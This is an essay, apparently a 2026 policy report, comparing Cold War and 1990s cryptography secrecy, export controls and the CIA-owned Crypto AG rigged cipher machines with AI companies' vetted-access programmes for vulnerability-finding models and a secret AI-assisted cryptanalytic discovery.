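Investors sold bitcoin before they knew who was right. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and the companies had not said whether those signatures were affected. The price fell from about $59,600 to about $43,200 in the four days to the afternoon of 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the joint statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people down. It quoted a US official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

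The government and the companies kept the method secret but publicized its existence. Valsorda's analysis then gave anyone looking for it a good idea of where to start. Diffie and Hellman's readers had a similar advantage in 1976, and they took only five months to find what they were looking for.

### Should the companies stop looking?

The NSA may also want to control who searches for such weaknesses. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic had been on hold since October. The sources also described proposed rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules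 would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

These rules would go well beyond the voluntary review of papers in the 1980s, because they would restrict research as well as publication. But the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a strong government role. He called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research Americans could not.

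Goldwasser took a position between them, supporting responsible disclosure that gives experts time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it threatens. But she said slowing the research itself would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Researchers trust ciphers that have survived attacks, so if they stop attacking ciphers, they also stop learning which ones are safe. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such financial interest would say the same.

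Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her argument in their joint statement to defend testing their models. It supports the testing, but it also implies that their secret won't last. If adversaries are likely to make similar discoveries anyway, withholding these can only delay when adversaries learn of them.

A pause in American research does not slow a foreign team that is already searching. It could reduce the number of employees who might leak a finding, or the number of results a spy could steal. But it also delays the discovery of any further weaknesses, perhaps including some in the replacement ciphers. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Stopping the public from using AI models to attack ciphers makes more sense, because it removes potential attackers while letting the companies' own researchers continue.

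### Withhold or publish?

There is a good case for having withheld the method in December 2026. The replacement ciphers already existed, so people could use the delay to install them. Publishing a working attack could have helped criminals and governments at once, and nobody could have taken it back. DES is an encouraging precedent, since its users were protected against an attack long before the attack became publicly known.

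But the DES designers fixed one cipher before anyone depended on it, whereas the internet has billions of devices to update. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of money and expertise, had expected to need several years to switch. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models were 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had made its discovery by the time it reportedly paused in October, a rival could have a comparable model by about January 2027, several months before the two companies plan to finish. The rival would still have to find the flaw, and the estimate is for general ability, not cryptography. Even so, secrecy seems unlikely to last until everyone has switched.

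Publication would most help those who were not briefed. Cloudflare could start planning with some idea of the problem, but a hospital or a small bank had to guess. Soghoian warned that organisations would rush their upgrades without enough planning or testing and bring down important systems by mistake. Publication would also let independent cryptographers judge how bad the weaknesses are. Those who know about them now are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy, and could lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke.

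The NSA also has a conflict of interest. While the weaknesses stay secret, the agency may be able to use them against foreign governments that haven't switched, just as it could use differential cryptanalysis against ciphers whose designers had never heard of it. This doesn't show that the agency is delaying disclosure for that reason, and it has urged people to abandon the affected ciphers, which it did not do for users of FEAL. But the public can't check how officials weighed intercepting messages against protecting them, so Soghoian argues that NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government, and that outside cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk.

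The companies and the government could name the affected ciphers and say roughly how badly they are weakened, while keeping the method secret for longer. Valsorda and Schneier have already named the most likely candidates, so an official list would probably help attackers less than it would help the people deciding what to replace first. Naming the ciphers would be a mistake if it revealed the method, and only people who have seen the findings can judge whether it would.

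They could also set a date for publishing the rest. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the manufacturer 90 days and then publish whether or not it has acted. Replacing the internet's public-key ciphers will take much longer, but a date would give everyone else a deadline and prevent the secret from being kept longer than necessary. IBM waited twenty years to explain the design of DES, and GCHQ waited twenty-four to reveal Cocks's cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI did not give a date in their joint statement.

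## Where cryptographers were trained and worked

A secret discovery stays secret longer when few people know enough to repeat it. In the 1950s and 1960s, almost every American who knew serious cryptography either worked for the government or held a security clearance. By 2000, there was also a large profession of cryptographers who worked openly. The controls did little to stop that profession from growing, but they affected who wrote the world's encryption software.

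### Learning cryptography inside the agencies

Johnson pointed out that codebreaking needed large staffs and expensive machines, which only governments could pay for. Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, told newcomers to the NSA that the agency had held a near-monopoly on the subject in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. Companies did sell cipher machines, but most were made abroad, particularly in Switzerland, and the market was small because many governments had begun to design their own. Little had appeared in print, especially about advanced codebreaking.

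The NSA taught its own recruits, who had to be American citizens, pass a security investigation and promise to keep what they learned secret for life. A retired codebreaker therefore couldn't write a textbook on the best techniques or teach them at a university, and a professor who wanted to start a course had very little material to teach.

Whitfield Diffie spent much of 1973 and 1974 travelling around the United States looking for people who would talk to him about cryptography. According to Steven Levy's history *Crypto*, Alan Konheim of IBM told Diffie almost nothing about his group's work at the company, but suggested that he contact Martin Hellman at Stanford.

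Clearances also brought industry experts under the same rules. When NSA officials learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting a cipher for general use, they gave him a clearance and worked with him on the cipher. It became DES, and Tuchman could no longer speak freely about its design.

Even other parts of the government struggled to find cryptographers. In November 1977 President Carter made the Commerce Department responsible for protecting government communications unrelated to national security. Boak reported that a few former NSA colleagues had joined the department to help it gain technical skills, and that it was hiring commercial research firms to develop more. Because these contracts were usually unclassified, NSA officials worried that the firms would publish what they found.

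Experienced people are also hard to replace in a closed profession. In 1979 Inman asked a panel under Arthur Hausman, the president of the electronics company Ampex, to assess one of the NSA's codebreaking divisions. Johnson recorded that the panel thought the division's work was better than ever, but warned that many important codebreakers had retired without effective replacements. The NSA had been shrinking for most of the decade, and it could hardly hire experienced people from elsewhere because almost nobody else was training them.

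Boak saw some advantages in outside research. He admitted that the NSA had "no monopoly on brains" and said that most military voice communications were still unprotected decades after the war. The agency's own equipment was expensive and took years to produce, so a cheaper commercial device might leave the government better off even if it was less secure. But he also reported a consensus within the agency that unrestrained academic work could harm its mission.

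### An open profession

Cryptographers held the first Crypto conference in 1981 at the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Registrants at the first Crypto Conference*, a list that one of them kept and the International Association for Cryptologic Research later put online, has 102 names. Seven people came from Bell Labs and five from Stanford, and about a quarter gave affiliations outside the United States. Diffie and Ralph Merkle, who had both studied with Hellman, worked for companies by then. Shafi Goldwasser was a graduate student at Berkeley.

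The list also includes a National Science Foundation official, someone from the Patent Office, and one of the *Science* reporters who had discovered that J. A. Meyer worked for the NSA. Three people came from the NSA. According to IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, one of them gave a talk about an agency programme in a session that covered funding, and another joined a panel on how to divide responsibility between national and commercial security. The agency was now taking part in the kind of meeting Meyer had warned against in his letter four years earlier.

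European researchers organised at about the same time. Schloss Dagstuhl's *System Security* (1992) describes a workshop at Burg Feuerstein in West Germany in March 1982 as Europe's first open research meeting on cryptography. By that summer there were enough conferences to need coordinating. David Kahn wrote in his report on Crypto '82, reprinted in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, that the conference's organiser, David Chaum, gathered a committee on the last day to plan an international association. Its members included Diffie, Kahn, a British businessman and a mathematician from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They founded the IACR in 1983.

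The field then grew quickly, as the association's main conferences show.

| Conference | People attending | Talks or accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto 1981 | 102 | 36 talks, unrefereed |
| Crypto 1995 | Over 300 | |
| Crypto 1997 | 506 | |
| Crypto 2001 | 497 | 34 |
| Crypto 2014 | About 400 | |
| Eurocrypt 2025 | Over 650 | 123 |
| Crypto 2025 | | 156 |

The 1995 figure comes from Gillogly and Syverson's *Notes on Crypto '95 invited talks by R. Morris and A. Shamir* (1995), and those for 1997 and 2001 come from IACR's *Membership Meeting Crypto 2001* (2001). UC Santa Barbara's *The People Behind the Code* (2014) says that attendance peaked at about 500 around 2000 and then settled at 300 to 400. Cryptographers had many other conferences to choose from by then, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the field shrank. IMDEA Software's *Eurocrypt closes its 44th edition with resounding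 success* (2025) reports that Eurocrypt accepted 123 of 624 submissions. Crypto 2025 accepted 156 papers (IACR, 2025), as many as were submitted to Crypto 2001.

Researchers published fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year in the early 1980s. In 2024 they posted 2,100 to the Cryptology ePrint Archive alone (*All papers in 2024*, 2024). The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the archive's editors check papers only lightly and many of the topics barely existed in 1982. But even if only one in five would have counted as cryptography then, output has more than quadrupled. The IACR now has trouble coping with the growth. In *Crypto 2025*, Abdalla (2025) asked IACR members whether they would prefer six parallel sessions at a conference or ten-minute talks.

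Most of the growth in attendance at Crypto came before 2000, while the export controls were still in force, and it stopped about the time the government relaxed them. So the controls did not prevent an open profession from forming. They may have slowed it, but nobody knows how many students chose another subject after reading about Meyer's letter or George Davida's secrecy order. The commercial internet is the most likely reason for the jump between 1995 and 1997, because companies suddenly needed people who understood encryption.

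The new profession was also much more international than the old one. Of the 497 people who registered for Crypto 2001, 220 came from the United States and the rest from 31 other countries, including 43 from South Korea and 39 from France. A rule like the NSA's, which limited jobs to American citizens, would have excluded more than half of the registrants.

### What the NSA paid for

Hardly any of the early academic work was independent of the government. Boak told his audience that government agencies paid for the overwhelming majority of serious unclassified research, which gave them leverage that nobody had yet used with much force. He thought this leverage was weak because most of the officials who awarded the grants had come from universities and sympathised with academic freedom.

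The NSA's own unclassified grants programme made its first award in the 1982 financial year, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The US Code's *Cryptologic research grant program* (2020), which authorises these grants, allows the director to approve one only if it is "clearly consistent with the national security". Hellman, once the agency's best-known academic opponent, was among the first to apply.

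NSA later stopped funding academic cryptography through its main mathematics programme. Its *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences* (2014) describes a programme that began in 1987 and supports algebra, number theory and three other branches of mathematics but "no longer accepts proposals that involve cryptology". In 2014 the programme funded 45 of 304 research proposals. The agency wants to avoid appearing to endorse particular approaches to cryptography, according to the rules for conference grants in its *Math Sciences Program*. Anyone the grants support, including students and speakers, must be an American citizen or permanent resident.

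The NSA also ran summer programmes in which students worked on its real problems, and it paid professors to spend a year there if they and their immediate families were citizens. The agency couldn't stop outsiders from learning mathematics, but these programmes gave it a chance to get to know the best of them early, which may have helped recruitment more than any restriction on publishing could.

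### Writing the code abroad

The export rules had a clearer effect on programmers than on researchers. An American could publish a paper on a new cipher and discuss it with foreign colleagues, but needed a licence to send them a working program. From the end of 1996, Americans also needed a licence to help foreigners develop strong encryption products, though not for ordinary teaching and academic discussion. Several of the most important free encryption programs therefore came from people outside the United States.

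One of these people was Eric Young, an Australian. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed Kerberos, a system for logging in securely to a network, but could export it only after removing the encryption and all the code that called it. Programmers called this version Bones. Young wrote his own implementation of the DES cipher, restored the missing calls and named the result eBones.

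In 1995 Young and another Australian, Tim Hudson, started SSLeay, a free implementation of the protocol Netscape had invented to protect web traffic. Anyone outside the United States could use it with full-length keys, while Netscape's exported browser was limited to 40-bit keys. RSA Data Security, a California company, later hired both men and opened an office in Brisbane in 1999 so it could sell strong encryption around the world. Other volunteers, many of them European, turned SSLeay into OpenSSL, which became one of the most widely used encryption libraries on the internet.

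OpenBSD, a free operating system that Theo de Raadt started in Calgary in 1995, had encryption built in. The project said on its website that this was possible because Canada placed no significant restriction on exporting free encryption software. It also asked for cryptographers to help, but said they must not be American.

FreeS/WAN was a program that encrypted internet traffic between Linux computers. John Gilmore, an American co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, started the project in 1996 but relied on programmers in Canada and other countries to write the code. According to its documentation, the project could not accept code from American citizens or residents, even to fix a small bug. Canada restricted the re-export of American goods, so a few lines from an American might have brought the whole program under American rules.

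Gilmore's team kept the ban after the United States relaxed its rules in 2000 because they feared that a later government might tighten them again. The ban made it awkward for Linux's main developers, some of whom lived in the United States, to adopt the program. In 2002 they added a different implementation to Linux, and FreeS/WAN closed two years later.

A few people did move because of the law. *The New York Times* reported in 1998 that Vincent Cate, an American programmer living on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, had given up his citizenship to work on encryption without breaking export law. But Young, Hudson and de Raadt already lived abroad. The export rules moved the work to them by preventing Americans from doing it, rather than by driving experts out of the country. There are no good figures for how many American programmers would otherwise have joined these projects.

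### Did the controls make Europe strong?

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for DES. Ten of the fifteen ciphers it accepted came from outside the United States. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The export controls may have contributed to this foreign success, because they had given foreign companies such as Brokat a reason to hire cryptographers.

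The controls are a poor explanation for Rijndael's European origin. An American professor was about as free as a Belgian one to design and publish a cipher. European cryptography was also well established before the fight over 40-bit keys. The research group at Leuven where Daemen and Rijmen earned their doctorates dates from the late 1970s, and Swiss companies, two of which sent people to Crypto '81, had been making cipher machines for decades.

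France fits this explanation even less well. Until the late 1990s it had some of the strictest encryption laws in the democratic world, and people needed official permission even to use strong encryption at home. Yet more people came to Crypto 2001 from France than from any other European country. France had an excellent tradition in mathematics and a large smart-card industry, which probably mattered more than either government's controls.

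European cryptographers also kept winning after the controls had mostly gone. In 2012 NIST chose a new standard hash function designed by Daemen and three colleagues, all of whom worked for European chip companies. The controls may have given European businesses a few extra years without serious American competition, and may have given some European cryptographers jobs. But NIST's decision to let foreigners compete was probably more important, because it let European cryptographers show the world how good they already were.

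### The AI workforce

Universities, not government agencies, have trained most AI researchers, and companies now hire most of their graduates. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2024 reports that in 2011 about 41% of people finishing AI doctorates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 42% stayed in academia. By 2022 the figures were 71% and 20%.

AI professors have also left universities for companies. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students at universities that lost professors this way went on to found fewer AI start-ups. No government ordered this move, but it means that a rule aimed at a few companies today would reach far more of the leading experts than the NSA could have reached in 1981, when cryptographers were scattered among universities, telephone laboratories and small firms.

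A large share of these researchers came from other countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so nearly two-thirds had earned it outside the United States. The study covered universities as well as companies, and it didn't record citizenship, which some of the foreign researchers will have since gained.

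Citizenship matters because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign under this rule, but people on student and work visas do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered foreign nationals based in the United States. One of the two models was available again within weeks, too soon for anyone to measure an effect on careers.

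Other policies provide better evidence. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2019 that more than 80% of foreign students who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed there afterwards. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals created about four jobs in their foreign offices for every ten skilled-worker visas they were refused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the Justice Department began a campaign in 2018 against Chinese economic espionage. They found that 61% had thought about leaving the country, though many people who consider leaving may never do so.

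In early 2025, the organisers of the Crypto conference expected some authors to have difficulty with travel and visas, so they announced that they would allow exceptions to the rule that authors present their papers in person, according to minutes published by IACR (2025).

It is still uncertain what would happen if the United States barred foreign nationals from working on its most capable models. Companies could not simply move the jobs abroad, as the companies in Glennon's study did, because they would also need a licence to send the model to a foreign office. They would have to obtain licences, keep foreign staff on less sensitive projects or let them go. Some of these staff would probably return to universities, where they might help to train more students. Others would join foreign competitors. Prospective doctoral students might also avoid the United States if they expected to be shut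 out of the best jobs there.

AI researchers who left would find it harder to continue their work than the encryption programmers did. Two Australians could write SSLeay on ordinary computers, but frontier AI requires far more computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI systems, and that the cost of training the leading models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A researcher who leaves an American company for a small European one may never train a frontier model again. The foreign employers best able to use such a researcher are therefore likely to be Chinese companies, which American officials would least like to help.

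## Who was allowed to hold the expertise

By the 1990s anyone could study cryptography, but an American company that wanted to sell a strong cipher abroad still had to show it to the NSA, which could keep its reasons secret. Controls like these can concentrate expertise even when they don't keep it secret, because somebody has to decide who gets the strong version. AI companies now make similar decisions under trusted access, where only vetted users get a powerful model or a less restricted version of it.

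### The NSA as examiner

NSA staff would sign agreements to protect the secrets of companies that consulted them early. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the full report of the National Research Council committee that reviewed the export rules, explains why the NSA and companies disagreed about how long licensing took. The NSA counted only the few weeks between a formal application and a decision, while companies also counted the earlier talks about how they would have to change the product.

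Many people outside government assumed that the NSA approved only ciphers it could easily break, so they took its approval as a sign of weakness. The committee objected that, by this reasoning, officials and companies could never agree on any level of encryption. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help a customer judge whether an approved product is safe. The NSA had strengthened one part of DES and weakened another, and outsiders took well over a decade to find out which was which.

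Officials had a reason to keep their standards vague, since companies would go right up to any exact limit they published and look for ways around it. But vague standards work only if companies trust the people applying them, and nearly all the industry representatives who spoke to the committee complained that decisions were unpredictable.

### Better terms for some companies

On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could get quick export approval if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) complained that the NSA had until then blocked exports even of antivirus software.

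Ronald Rivest had designed both ciphers for RSA Data Security, which kept the designs secret and required other companies to buy a licence. Officials usually approved other 40-bit ciphers too, but only after reviewing each product. The agreement therefore gave software companies a reason to pay RSA Data Security for ciphers that independent experts hadn't been able to check. Both designs later leaked onto the internet. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quotes a critic who warned that 40-bit keys would "promulgate a false sense of security".

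The State Department published the detailed conditions in its own newsletter rather than as formal regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment. A company with lawyers in Washington could follow such changes more easily than two programmers working on their own.

Four years later, the Bureau of Export Administration (1996) offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption in return for work on key recovery, and expected them to help build the international infrastructure for it. In the first eight months, 37 companies submitted plans, including some of the largest in the industry. Officials approved 32 and rejected none. A company with an approved plan could offer foreign customers encryption with 65,536 times as many possible keys as a competitor limited to 40 bits.

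Several exporters objected to having their progress reviewed every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing*. Some large companies got even better terms. O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography* reports that in June 1997 Netscape and Microsoft got permission to sell 128-bit encryption to banks for financial transactions. The government dropped the plans and reviews in 1998, so the companies that had made promises kept their advantage for less than two years.

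Large companies struggled with the export rules too. One American bank told the committee that if a US citizen worked on its encryption software in England, the software might fall under American controls. But large companies had lawyers and experience. The committee concluded that small ones were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether.

It based this conclusion on testimony, and nobody counted the products that small companies decided not to make. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because legal advice costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue. Well-connected companies also had legal ways around the rules. They could sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would then add the encryption. RSA Data Security announced it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software, which might be stronger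 than anything RSA could freely export.

### The cipher company the CIA owned

Most governments that bought cipher machines during the Cold War could not judge how good the machines were. Many bought from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland founded by Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer. Hagelin had become rich in the Second World War by selling a machine design to the US Army, which had 140,000 of the machines made. He was a friend of William Friedman, who became the NSA's chief cryptologist.

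After the war, the United States could read the messages of most countries that used Hagelin's machines. Friedman visited the factory in 1946 and warned that the improved models would end this. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history based largely on leaked CIA and German documents, Hagelin made an unwritten agreement in the 1950s to sell his best machines only to approved countries. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing. It paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

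When Hagelin was ready to retire, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) dates the purchase to 4 June 1970. Each agency paid half the price, about $7 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm helped hide the ownership. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1994. Journalists revealed the full story only in February 2020, after the company had been dissolved.

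The owners weakened the ciphers in a way that customers were unlikely to notice. An electronic cipher machine of that period produced a long stream of bits that looked random. The sender's machine added the stream to the message, and the receiver's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. The system was secure only if an eavesdropper who learned part of the stream couldn't predict the rest.

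Many machines made the stream with shift registers. A simple one is a row of 16 bits. At each step the machine outputs the bit at one end, moves the others along, and fills the gap with the sum of the bits at certain fixed positions. The output can run for 65,535 steps before it repeats, and it looks random to a casual observer. But a mathematician who has 32 consecutive bits can work out the positions and predict everything that follows. Correctly guessing seven letters of a telegram would be enough to get those bits.

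Crypto AG's machines were more complicated than this, but the NSA exploited the same fact, that output can look random and still be predictable. Its mathematicians designed ciphers that appeared sound but that the agency could break with enough computing power. A CIA front company passed the designs to Crypto AG, sometimes through the American electronics company Motorola. The BND sent its own suggestions through Siemens. The CIA and the NSA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice on how to use the machines securely.

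Daily Sabah (2020) reported that some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, bought machines from Crypto AG. According to the CIA's internal history, messages from these machines made up about 40% of all the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s. In 1988 the codebreakers decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of Iran's traffic. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, decrypted messages revealed that its leader, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy.

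A comparison with another supplier suggests that the operation's success was real, although the CIA's historian had reason to make it look good. By the end of the 1970s, the NSA could read 96% of the messages it intercepted from Crypto AG's electronic machines, compared with about 7% for new machines from Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies didn't control.

Because the United States knew so much, we can also ask what it should have done about it. The South American dictatorships that worked together to hunt down their opponents in the 1970s used Crypto AG machines too. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) raises the question of what American officials therefore knew about the atrocities in Argentina.

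### Why the buyers had to be ignorant

The operation was in danger whenever a customer employed a good mathematician. Italy and Egypt found weaknesses in one model in 1976, Yugoslav experts showed two visiting employees how to break another in 1978, and Argentina's navy found a flaw in a third in 1979. The company usually responded with an improved cipher that the NSA could still break, though with more effort.

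The owners also had to keep most of Crypto AG's engineers from understanding the business. In 1979 one of them, Jürg Spörndli, discovered that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message could break the company's main line of machines, of which it had sold more than 1,700. Crypto Museum thinks he probably worked this out after attending a seminar by Martin Hellman. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher the NSA couldn't break. The factory built 50 machines with it before the agency could replace the cipher, and the owners allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

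The head of research, Peter Frutiger, went further and gave Syria a secure replacement for a rigged voice encryptor. The chief executive fired him in 1977, against the wishes of the NSA, which feared what an angry former employee might say. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and had left for reasons of conscience.)

The owners needed an expert who would keep the secret, and they found one in Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. Customers trusted him because of his academic reputation. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina discovered that Britain had been reading its messages, and it demanded an explanation. Widman blamed an old voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were secure, so Argentina kept buying them.

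When Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, an American company, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence. He could be confident because the NSA had a say in the decision. So American export controls could protect a rigged Swiss product from American competition.

Changing suppliers was not necessarily safer. Egypt eventually moved to an Austrian company that the BND also controlled at the time, though it is unclear how far the agency could weaken that company's machines. Dobson lists four German makers of encryption technology that the BND controlled too. A government without its own cryptographers had no good way to tell whether a supplier was honest.

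By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it harder to design weaknesses that would survive academic scrutiny. Foreign governments had learned a lot from the public debate about public-key cryptography, and some, including Iraq, began making their own equipment. Admiral Inman had warned of something like this in 1979. Open research gradually reduced the NSA's advantage over foreign governments, but the CIA still thought Crypto AG was worth buying outright in 1994.

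### Vetted users of AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to the model so they could repair their software. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

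The government became more involved in choosing users that June, after its export order had led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an annex to Lutnick's letter listed these organisations. Foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model.

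The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few partners and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the company did this at the government's request and described it as a short-term step. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite what OpenAI considered optimal.

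Other programmes are less exclusive. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individual security researchers apply by proving their identity. In April OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved business customers in the United States. It said it would check whether customers were doing legitimate research and had adequate security and oversight.

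| Programme | Who could take part | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | 11 launch partners and about 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | Listed American organisations | Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6, first release | A small group of partners | OpenAI, which told the government who they were |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals and companies that defend software | OpenAI |
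| GPT-Rosalind | Approved American businesses and research organisations | OpenAI |

These programmes are much more open than Crypto AG was, since the public knows that they exist and who runs them. But outsiders can't easily judge the decisions about who gets access. Even descriptions of the Mythos 5 partners differed. Anthropic called them organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", Reddie described major companies and government agencies, and Sobhan referred to a small group of American cybersecurity firms. An applicant who is turned down can't easily tell whether a competitor with a similar record got in.

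Reddie argues that AI companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their commercial interests don't always match the public's. Several Glasswing partners sell security products or cloud services, so early access may help them compete with smaller rivals as well as defend against hackers. The 1990s export rules created a similar problem by letting Microsoft and Netscape offer banks something that other companies couldn't. AI companies can reduce this problem by making access cheap for smaller organisations. Anthropic's free credits and OpenAI's identity checks do this to some extent, and they cost an applicant far less than hiring an export lawyer.

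Customers outside the programmes get a weaker product, much as foreigners once got browsers with 40-bit encryption. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public that April, it said openly that it had tried to reduce the model's hacking abilities during training. Buyers can also test how well a model finds bugs, whereas few of Crypto AG's customers could test a cipher for hidden weaknesses. It would be much harder to discover that a model worked well in general but had been built to miss certain flaws. There is no evidence that any AI company has built such a model, but customers who can use a model only through the company's servers would have trouble checking.

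### Do defenders get a head start?

The main argument for trusted access is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model, and some good evidence supports it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in a single release in April 2026. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes. Everyone who updated Firefox benefited, including people who could never have qualified for access. Export-grade encryption brought no comparable benefit to the people limited to it.

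Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. It published hashes of some of its reports so that anyone could later confirm that it had not altered them. This is a clever way to let outsiders check secret reports once they are safe to release, but outsiders can't tell how many serious flaws there were until the reports come out.

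The head start may also be short. Later in April the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. The public could already use GPT-5.5, although with safeguards against misuse. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, showed eight other models the faulty code behind one of Anthropic's best-known discoveries, and all eight spotted the flaw. This suggests that attackers could do some of the same work with models they already had. It doesn't show that those models could have replaced Mythos Preview, because AISLE had told them where to look, which is a large part of the work.

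Vetted access can leak, too. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems around the time Anthropic announced the programme. They were apparently curious rather than malicious. A few weeks of exclusive access can still be valuable if defenders use them well, but each additional partner adds another way for access to leak.

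A head start also helps some defenders more than others. Firefox's users needed only the update, but a foreign hospital or ministry that wrote its own software would need access to a model, or to someone who had it. Most countries can't train a comparable model themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud services with the chips AI needs. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative makes other countries more dependent on a few foreign providers, and pushes some users towards systems that nobody monitors.

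Some European politicians drew a similar conclusion from the June shutdown and called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Iraq had responded to its dependence on foreign cipher machines by making its own, but building a frontier model takes far more money and computing power. Many governments will have to choose between an American model they can't inspect and a weaker open-weight one they can run themselves.

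## What the controls did to security

Crypto AG's customers had no easy way to tell how weak their machines were, but people who bought export-grade software could look up the key length and work out how long an attacker would need to try every key. In July 1998 they also got a good estimate of the attacker's speed, when EFF publicly cracked DES with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours.

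### How long a short key lasts

Rambus, which now owns the firm that designed EFF's machine, reports that the machine tested more than 92 billion keys a second and had more than 37,000 search units running when it found the key. The table below rounds the speed to 90 billion. The machine could test only DES keys, so the other rows assume that someone could build an equally fast machine for another cipher.

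| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.05 seconds | The TEA1 radio cipher |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Export-grade browsers |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 52 minutes | The NSA's proposal for DES |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days | DES |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | IBM's proposal for DES |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years | Browsers sold in American shops |

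These are the longest possible times. On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, and EFF found it after about a quarter. In a contest earlier that year, volunteers who linked their computers over the internet took 39 days and tried 85% of the keys before finding the right one, according to Diffie (1998), who wrote the foreword to EFF's book about the machine.

An agency with one such machine could have read about 14,000 messages a day if each had its own 40-bit key, but only one message every four or five days if the keys had 56 bits. With the longer keys, an agency that could have read almost anyone's messages would have had to choose its targets or buy many more machines. This helps explain why officials and companies argued for years over the difference between the two key lengths.

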